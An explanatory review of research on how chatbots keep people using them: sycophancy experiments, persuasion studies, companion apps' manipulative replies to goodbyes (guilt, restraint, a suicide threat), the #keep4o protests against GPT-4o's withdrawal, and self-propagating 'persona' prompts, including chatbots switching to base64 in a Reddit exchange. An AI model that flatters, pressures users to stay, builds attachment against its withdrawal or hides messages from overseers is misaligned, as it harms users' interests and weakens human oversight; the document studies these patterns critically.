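Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a person at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot. One was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the chatbot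 again for similar questions.

People rated their willingness to use the chatbot again 0.61 points higher on average for the flattering version, an increase of 13%. They also trusted that version more and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher. Those who got flattering answers felt more strongly that they had been in the right, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Willingness to use the chatbot again was also 13% higher in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary conflict.

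Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people in the journal version, which has the same title. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. Flattery again made people more willing to return, and they were more willing to return to a supposed human than to an AI.

These figures measure intentions that people reported minutes after one conversation or one reply. The flattering chatbot was also compared with one that told people they were wrong, so some of the difference could come from people avoiding criticism. The difference doesn't show how flattery compares with a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

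In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. For the neutral chatbot, one model call wrote each reply and a second removed any validating language. When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

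A longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about personal problems, and each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from it and from people close to them. They still leaned toward people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale when the chatbot was flattering rather than neutral. The effect is small, and it is again a difference in stated inclination.

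In the same experiment, about 84% of the people who had a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers had scheduled the sessions and paid a $10 bonus for finishing them, so people had a good reason to return whichever version they used.

Flattery might shorten some conversations. In another of the team's experiments, people who had discussed a problem with the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. Someone might therefore ask fewer questions about one argument but still return to the chatbot when they have another.

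*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looked at what people asked during three weeks with a sycophantic, a balanced or a challenging AI. The use of AI for subjective personal questions trended upward in all three groups, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them (p = 0.990). The rise was significant in the sycophantic group and not in the balanced one, but without a difference between the groups, this doesn't show that flattery caused it. People may ask a chatbot more personal questions as they get used to it.

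Some people dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behavior, while 1.3% included reports that it had damaged users' trust. One user was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, and later felt foolish for believing that. Because these are shares of discussions, they can't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

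In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an objective chatbot scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales, than the baseline version, which was already fairly sycophantic. Two deliberately sycophantic versions also scored higher than the objective one on satisfaction, but by no more than the baseline did. This suggests a company could lose approval by removing flattery from a typical chatbot but gain little by adding more.

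### Can an answer change what people believe or want?

The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a given position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

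The models persuaded best when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques such as moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

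Extra training could have a larger effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added about 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

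The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Few people would check 25 claims, so an answer can seem well supported even if many of its claims are false.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion, so an eight-point shift would shrink to about three points. The effects may be weaker outside such experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a later field experiment, found little change after much longer exposure.

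These are measures of attitude, which can change without changing behavior. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizable effects on behavior, including signing real petitions and donating to charity. That makes it more plausible that a chatbot could persuade someone to use it again, but the experiments didn't test this.

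A political argument also gives most people no particular reason to reopen a chatbot. Answers that change what people believe about the chatbot or its alternatives seem more likely to bring them back. If an answer convinces the woman with the headache that doctors never take headaches seriously, she will probably take her next question to the chatbot. Whether such an answer is fair persuasion or manipulation is a separate question.

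The 2025 experiments contain one measure of continued use. People received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting, but it doesn't show that persuasive replies kept them there. They might have stayed just as long with a chatbot that discussed politics without taking a side.

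### Do people stop checking and deciding for themselves?

Someone who checks an answer and finds it wrong has a reason not to ask again. If a friendly tone discouraged people from checking, they could keep using a chatbot that often misled them.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people who answered six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some people got neutral replies, while others got the same content with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

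Warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers. It roughly doubled the odds of agreement, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.03), and the effect wasn't statistically significant when right and wrong answers were combined.

Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers. Checking varied far more from person to person. For example, 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the task, so checking could also have affected it.

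The experiment also provides some evidence about closing offers, because every warm reply ended with one. People who saw these replies were not significantly more likely to send the chatbot a message. This result measures actual behavior, but it is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from a tenfold fall in the odds of replying to more than a doubling. The survey also gave people little reason to chat, because they had six questions to answer and the chatbot had already suggested an answer to each.

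A person can also let a chatbot make decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to look for conversations that might lead someone to false beliefs, to judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards.

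According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and about one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rates.

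Some of the conversations show how handing a decision to Claude can lead directly to another request. People asked Claude to write messages to a romantic partner, sent them almost unchanged, and came straight back to ask how to answer the reply. Some of these exchanges went on for more than 50 turns. After Claude has written five messages, the user may find the sixth harder to write alone, because the partner is used to Claude's style and the user hasn't practiced. But these examples have no comparison group, so they can't show how many users would have kept asking anyway.

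Anthropic stresses that users rarely seemed to be passive victims. They asked for verdicts and scripts and mostly accepted what they got, which makes it harder to blame the outputs alone for their later requests. Still, a reply that asked what the user wanted to say might have led to a different next request.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs that the user had been harmed, ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's scripts or moral judgments, often with regret. Ratings were still above average when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

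A thumbs-up measures approval, not whether the user comes back, and few users may give one. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a user from one to the next. It could therefore miss people who send a disastrous message, give up on Claude, and never reopen the conversation to say so. Their decision not to use it again matters because that is how human initiation is supposed to work as a check.

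### Do people return because the answers are good?

The simplest objection to this is that people come back to chatbots because the answers help them. Much of the evidence fits that explanation. Cheng's participants rated the flattering answers as better, and Ibrahim's found the flattering conversations more helpful. Feeling understood is also a real benefit, and may be all someone wanted after a bad day.

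But people's ratings can't settle the question if flattery raises them too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to supply evidence for whatever the user already believed. According to the paper, such a conversation feels productive because the user keeps seeing examples that fit their idea and never sees the ones that might disprove it.

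People may also want to keep using a chatbot for reasons other than enjoying it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used chatbots designed to build a relationship with them. Over four weeks, how much people liked these chatbots diverged from how much they wanted to keep using them, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

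Complaints about GPT-5 are weaker evidence of the same kind. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 30.5% of complaints on the Reddit forum in the week after GPT-5's release involved emotional engagement, such as companionship or therapy, although these uses made up only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use. People who rely on a chatbot emotionally may be more likely to post about it. Still, many of those who missed the old model valued it for more than correct answers.

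An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the style of the answers, checking their accuracy independently, and counting who returns without being paid or reminded. The invented results in the table show the share of people who come back within 30 days.

| Style | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 30% |
| Flattering | 44% | 38% |

The two rows differ, which suggests that flattery as well as accuracy affects whether people return. Flattery makes the most difference when the answers are wrong. Inaccuracy lowers the share of users who return by ten percentage points for a plain chatbot, but by only six for a flattering one. That would be worrying, because users would be less likely to stop using the system when they had good reason to.

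The researchers would also need to record why people came back. A good answer can remove the need to return, so someone who asks about the same headache again may have been poorly served the first time, while someone who brings a new problem may trust the chatbot. Asking people some weeks later how the advice had turned out would help show whether those who learned it was bad kept using the chatbot.

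AI companies could run most of this experiment as an A/B test, like the tests of conversation starters. They could vary only the style of the answers, then compare the results for questions the model got right with those for questions it got wrong, so they wouldn't have to give anyone a wrong answer on purpose.

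## How do chatbots affect the decision to stop?

The argument from human initiation depends most on people being able to stop. People can stop at once by closing the app, but someone who types "goodbye" first lets the chatbot reply once more, and reads that reply before leaving.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008. The share was 11.5% for Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% for an earlier experiment on loneliness. It rose above half in some of the longest conversations, though a long conversation also gives these expressions more chances to appear. Most people seem to leave without saying goodbye, so a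 chatbot's reply to a goodbye can't affect them.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types.

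| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | Offering to show a selfie from today | 15.5% |
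| Restraining the user | Describing a grab at the user's arm, then "No, you're not going" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, produced no such replies in 200 goodbyes, and including it would lower the overall rate to 31%.

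Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that companies use these tactics to make money, but Chai both carried advertising and sold extras, and its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. The choice of character may also matter, because on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A jealous or clingy character might object to a goodbye even if the company had done nothing to encourage it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced the replies.

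A chatbot can stay in character while letting a user leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, checks whether a chatbot pressures a user who wants to stop. In one of its examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays a bartender whose customer wants to pay and walk home. The chatbot closes the tab and wishes the customer a safe trip. This is a single conversation, and the customer had explicitly asked not to be talked into staying.

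### Do the tactics keep people chatting?

To measure the effect of manipulative replies to a goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People could then click a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for staying but didn't know about it beforehand.

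The table shows what people did on average after Jessie's reply. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
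| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurting the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" hook. The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none. In absolute terms, the hook added a little over three messages and 82 seconds.

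The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after saying goodbye. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% included a polite reply, and one person told a chatbot that had described grabbing their arm, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The tactics therefore delayed people more than they changed their minds. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone would have come back the next day. Its participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people with their own reasons to leave might be harder to delay.

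### Curiosity and anger

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement, which counts against the objection that people return to chatbots because they like the answers. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote back briefly to object.

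A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the "one more thing" reply. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged at about 57. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so this is good evidence that the hook made people curious and made them stay. The evidence that they stayed because they were curious is weaker, since the researchers didn't assign curiosity itself and people rated their feelings after chatting. Still, the explanation is plausible, because "one more thing" hints at information without giving it, as did the ChatGPT answer that mentioned a haircut mistake without naming it.

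### The most effective tactic costs the company least

In the separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an imaginary companion app. Replies in which the app claimed to be hurt or described physically restraining the user made people more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The replies describing restraint also raised their agreement that the company deserved to be sued, from 17 to 37 on a 100-point scale.

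"One more thing" raised none of these, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that responded to complaints and cancellations might therefore drop the clingy replies but keep "one more thing", which holds people longest. Lawmakers writing limits for companion chatbots face the same problem, because the most effective tactic may produce few complaints. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. But the participants imagined a single conversation, and someone who gets the same message every night may tire of it.

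A newer summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. Learning to recognise such manipulation might therefore offer some protection. De Freitas and colleagues have replicated their main result, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### Leaving a companion for good

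In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after finishing an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another told a Character.AI character that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left.

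Both relationships did end. In the long run, the suicide threat worked against retention, because it left the woman afraid to try another AI relationship. She had been talking to a user-made character based on a mentally ill figure from a book she didn't know, so the threat may have come from the role. A third participant wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to his decision. He attributed this to how lifelike the characters looked when they moved and waved, which wouldn't show up in a study of their words.

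These interviews show pressure that an audit of five-message conversations would miss. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He hadn't mentioned leaving, but he ended up asking what was worrying it. The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, especially since the researchers approached some people who had already posted about their relationships.

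### Does heavy use make stopping harder?

Attachment to a chatbot could make it harder to stop using it, even if the chatbot answers every goodbye politely. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined attachment to ChatGPT in two studies in 2025.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

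People randomly assigned to use a chatbot by text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.56 for those given a neutral voice and 6.16 for those given an engaging voice. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can change how long people use it. Voice users may have spent more time than text users partly because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it.

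People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month-long trial, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The dependence score is the trial's closest measure of how hard stopping would be, because it covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

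These links with heavy use are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent beyond the daily minimum. Adjusting for people's scores near the start helps, but a breakup in the second week might still have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have felt after a month without one.

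Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using voice were less dependent than those using text. But voice also increased the time people spent, so comparing people with equal use leaves out part of voice's effect on dependence. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, reports that an engaging voice didn't produce worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. That counts against the idea that a more appealing chatbot always makes people more dependent.

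*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations. Such content was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. An average over all users therefore reveals little about the people who would find it hardest to stop.

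Phang and colleagues also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to the model, such as a new voice or personality. OpenAI made a much larger change in August 2025.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it returned only for paying subscribers.

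*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who had used the model as a creative partner in a business, complained of losing it without notice.

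Many people also objected to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not what most users thought.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said newer models now offered more control over personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

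More people cared than that percentage suggests. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and 0.1% of the 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025 would still be 400,000 people. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent.

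This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision, but the withdrawal was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, the service that lets other software call OpenAI's models. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI did remove the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### Can a company switch off a model that people want?

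OpenAI was able to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT both times. In August it reversed its decision because customers protested, which delayed the removal by six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI could also offer its newer models as an easy substitute, whereas a company with only one product would lose far more by withdrawing it.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August as part of a product launch, so the withdrawal is a poor test of what a company would do in an emergency. If OpenAI had discovered that the model was about to cause serious harm, it would have had much stronger reasons to ignore the protests. The decision would be harder if some staff considered a model unsafe and many customers loved it. There were signs of this in November 2025, when subscribers could still use GPT-4o. Wu records that an OpenAI employee publicly called it "insufficiently aligned" that month and hoped it would die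 soon.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model planning for its own survival, because people can become attached through ordinary conversations and then campaign to keep it. They can also have good reasons, such as work that depends on the model. But a company that listens to its users when it decides whether to withdraw a model is relying on judgments that the model's answers helped to form.

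The way a company withdraws a model may affect how people respond. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people who blamed the platform for a loss and thought it could be reversed could get stuck in long attempts to undo it. Closure was easier when users chose the ending and it was clearly final. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, which showed users that a withdrawal could be reversed and may have encouraged more of them to protest in February.

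## What happens when users feed model-written text back into a model?

A model-written prompt is text produced by a model that later becomes part of the input to the same model or another one. This happens routinely within a single chat, because the product normally sends the model's earlier answers back to it with each new message. Some text also remains after the conversation ends, and a person may send it to a model weeks later without reading it.

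Common forms include:

- A user asks a chatbot to improve a rough request, then sends the improved version.
- When a chat gets long, the user asks for a summary and pastes it into a new chat.
- A chatbot drafts custom instructions, the standing preferences that a product adds to every conversation.
- A chatbot saves notes about the user, called memories, and the product adds them to later conversations.
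- A coding assistant writes an instruction file, which it then reads at the start of later sessions.

By 2022, researchers were using language models to write prompts and keeping the prompts that scored best on a task. People who feed model-written text back into a model in everyday use seldom test it this way.

Suggested questions on buttons are also model-written prompts, but they are short, and the user sees each one before clicking. With longer text, it is easier to approve it once and then reuse it without rereading. Suppose the woman with the headache accepts a model-written diary entry to paste into the chat each morning, and it ends with "suggest one more possible trigger". She decides every morning whether to paste the entry, but she may have considered that last line only on the first day, if at all.

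### Following an instruction file

Instruction files for coding assistants are the easiest form to follow, because they are ordinary files that anyone on a project can open. They usually have names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and they describe how a project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. A file typically passes through these steps:

1. A developer types a command that asks the assistant to create the file.
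2. The assistant looks through the project's code and writes it.
3. The developer reads the file, edits it, or adds it to the shared project unread.
4. When anyone on the team starts a session, the software loads the file along with their request. Nobody has to look at it.
5. The assistant follows the instructions while it works.

A person would naturally read the text only at the third step, but *Agent READMEs* (2025), a survey of 2,303 of these files, found that they are generally long and difficult to read.

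After that, one decision can affect many calls. If ten developers each start five sessions a day, a line in the file enters 250 sessions in a working week. A developer starts each session, but most of the developers may never have seen the line.

### Do model-written instruction files help?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding assistants on real programming tasks. They ran each task without an instruction file and with one that a model had written using the assistant's recommended command. For 138 tasks from lesser-known projects, they also tried the file the project's developers had supplied. The table shows average changes compared with no file.

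| Tasks | Source of the file | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular projects | Model | −0.5% | +20% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | Model | −2% | +23% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | Developers | +2.4% | up to +19% |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount compared with having no file. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones on the same tasks (p = 0.038). This comparison is relevant to whether it helps for a developer to read the file before it is used, because the model-written files were used unedited, while people had probably written or edited the others. But developers also know things about a project that aren't in its code, so the experiment can't show how much a quick read-through would help.

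The model-written files failed even though the assistants acted on them. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, the assistants used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. A sentence written in one session can therefore change what assistants do in later ones without improving the results.

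More capable models did not reliably write better files. Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker assistants files that stronger models had written, and the assistants' success rate rose by 2% on one set of tasks and fell by 3% on the other.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer assistants and also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with one, while OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The test covered only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take at least 120. It also didn't compare files by who wrote them.

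In Khatri's test, one project's file included a useful instruction, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set about 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished nearly a quarter sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, but it makes sense because an assistant can't easily tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

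### Memories that users didn't ask for

A developer has to run a command to get an instruction file, but a chatbot can save a memory in the middle of a conversation about something else.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT records that 80 regular users had requested and donated. Only 4% of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, change or forget something. The researchers detected these requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed some requests phrased differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

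OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review, change or delete what it has saved. But they can check a note only after the model has written it, and only if they think to look.

Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since a reasonable inference can go beyond someone's words. However, 52% of all notes contained psychological information, and such notes can turn a passing mood into a lasting description. One example note records that a user has a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions.

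In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five assistants wrote their own memory notes on an earlier chat about something like a dinner menu or organising a garage. When the user had made a passing remark in that chat, between 78% and 100% of each assistant's notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made the remark.

The effect on later answers was much less consistent. When the earlier chat included the remark, DeepSeek left out information that mattered for a decision eight percentage points more often than when the same chat didn't include it, and Claude Haiku did so four points more often. The increases for the other three assistants weren't statistically significant. For Gemini, even the chat without the remark raised omissions from 16% to 27%, so an unrelated conversation and its notes can make a later answer worse without containing any misleading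 description of the user.

### Do people edit what the model wrote?

Little research measures whether people edit prompts that a system suggests. The closest evidence is *Promptile* (2026), a study of a tool that finds reusable fragments in a person's past chatbot conversations and suggests them for new prompts. Fifteen of its 16 participants changed at least one suggested fragment. That figure would include someone who changed one fragment and accepted twenty others, so it doesn't show how often people accept suggestions unchanged. People may also find it easier to correct a prompt based on their own past requests than one a model has written from scratch.

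Studies of other kinds of writing suggest that people often edit AI suggestions lightly or not at all. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants answered emails using AI suggestions, and 30% of the emails consisted entirely of unedited suggestions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who edited a suggestion often kept its central framing. One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers read this edit as a shift to a more qualified stance, but the participant still kept the AI's main claim.

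People might check a prompt even less carefully than an email, since no other person will read it and they can try again. But a bad prompt often produces a visibly bad answer, which gives them a reason to fix it.

### Why does the same text keep coming back?

Text can recur because it is useful. A good summary saves someone from explaining their project again in every new chat, and the warning about slow tests saved time for Claude Code. You can check whether the text is useful by removing it and seeing if the results get worse.

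Text can also recur because people pass it on unread. An instruction file will load in every session until someone deletes it, even if it doesn't help or contains mistakes. A team could test whether anyone reads the file by planting a harmless error in it and seeing how long it takes someone to notice.

Finally, some text recurs because it includes a request to copy it. Chain letters can circulate for years this way without being useful or true. A researcher could test how much the request matters by deleting it and seeing whether people copy the rest less often.

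These reasons can overlap. A chatbot might begin a project summary with "Paste this into our next chat", which is both a request to copy the text and helpful advice. Such a request is more worrying when it keeps people copying text they would otherwise have stopped using.

### Prompts said to recreate a persona

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, contains the best-known reports of chatbot text that spreads like a chain letter. In about April 2025, users began posting on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious persona. The personas wrote about similar topics, especially spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Most cases began with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

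Some of these users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few of them on GPT-5, and about half worked. Users also made what she calls "spores", longer records of a particular persona that let them continue it in a new chat or on another company's model. A spore is much like a summary that someone pastes into a new chat to continue a work task, except that people sometimes share spores widely.

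Some users also carried messages between two chatbots by pasting each one's reply into a Reddit thread. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The users could have decoded it with a free online tool, but Lopez presumes that they no longer knew what they were posting. She decoded the messages and found that one set out a posting schedule and a first task for recruits, which was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report back. There is no sign that anyone followed the schedule.

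Lopez searched for cases by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. When a reader asked, she had recorded 115 specific cases, and she guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear what a user had typed before a persona appeared.

Lopez's original post called it "a very consistent development" for personas to start a project, such as spreading seeds or founding an online community. Her later article for CivAI, *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), reports that this happened in only about 30% of cases. It also reports that about half the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting this kind of material since OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, though some of those people might have lost interest anyway.

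### Did the text cause its own spread?

Part of the pattern comes from how the cases were found. A Reddit search for people who post their chatbot's writing misses anyone who tried a seed, got a strange answer and closed the app. It also misses anyone who talked to a similar persona for months in private.

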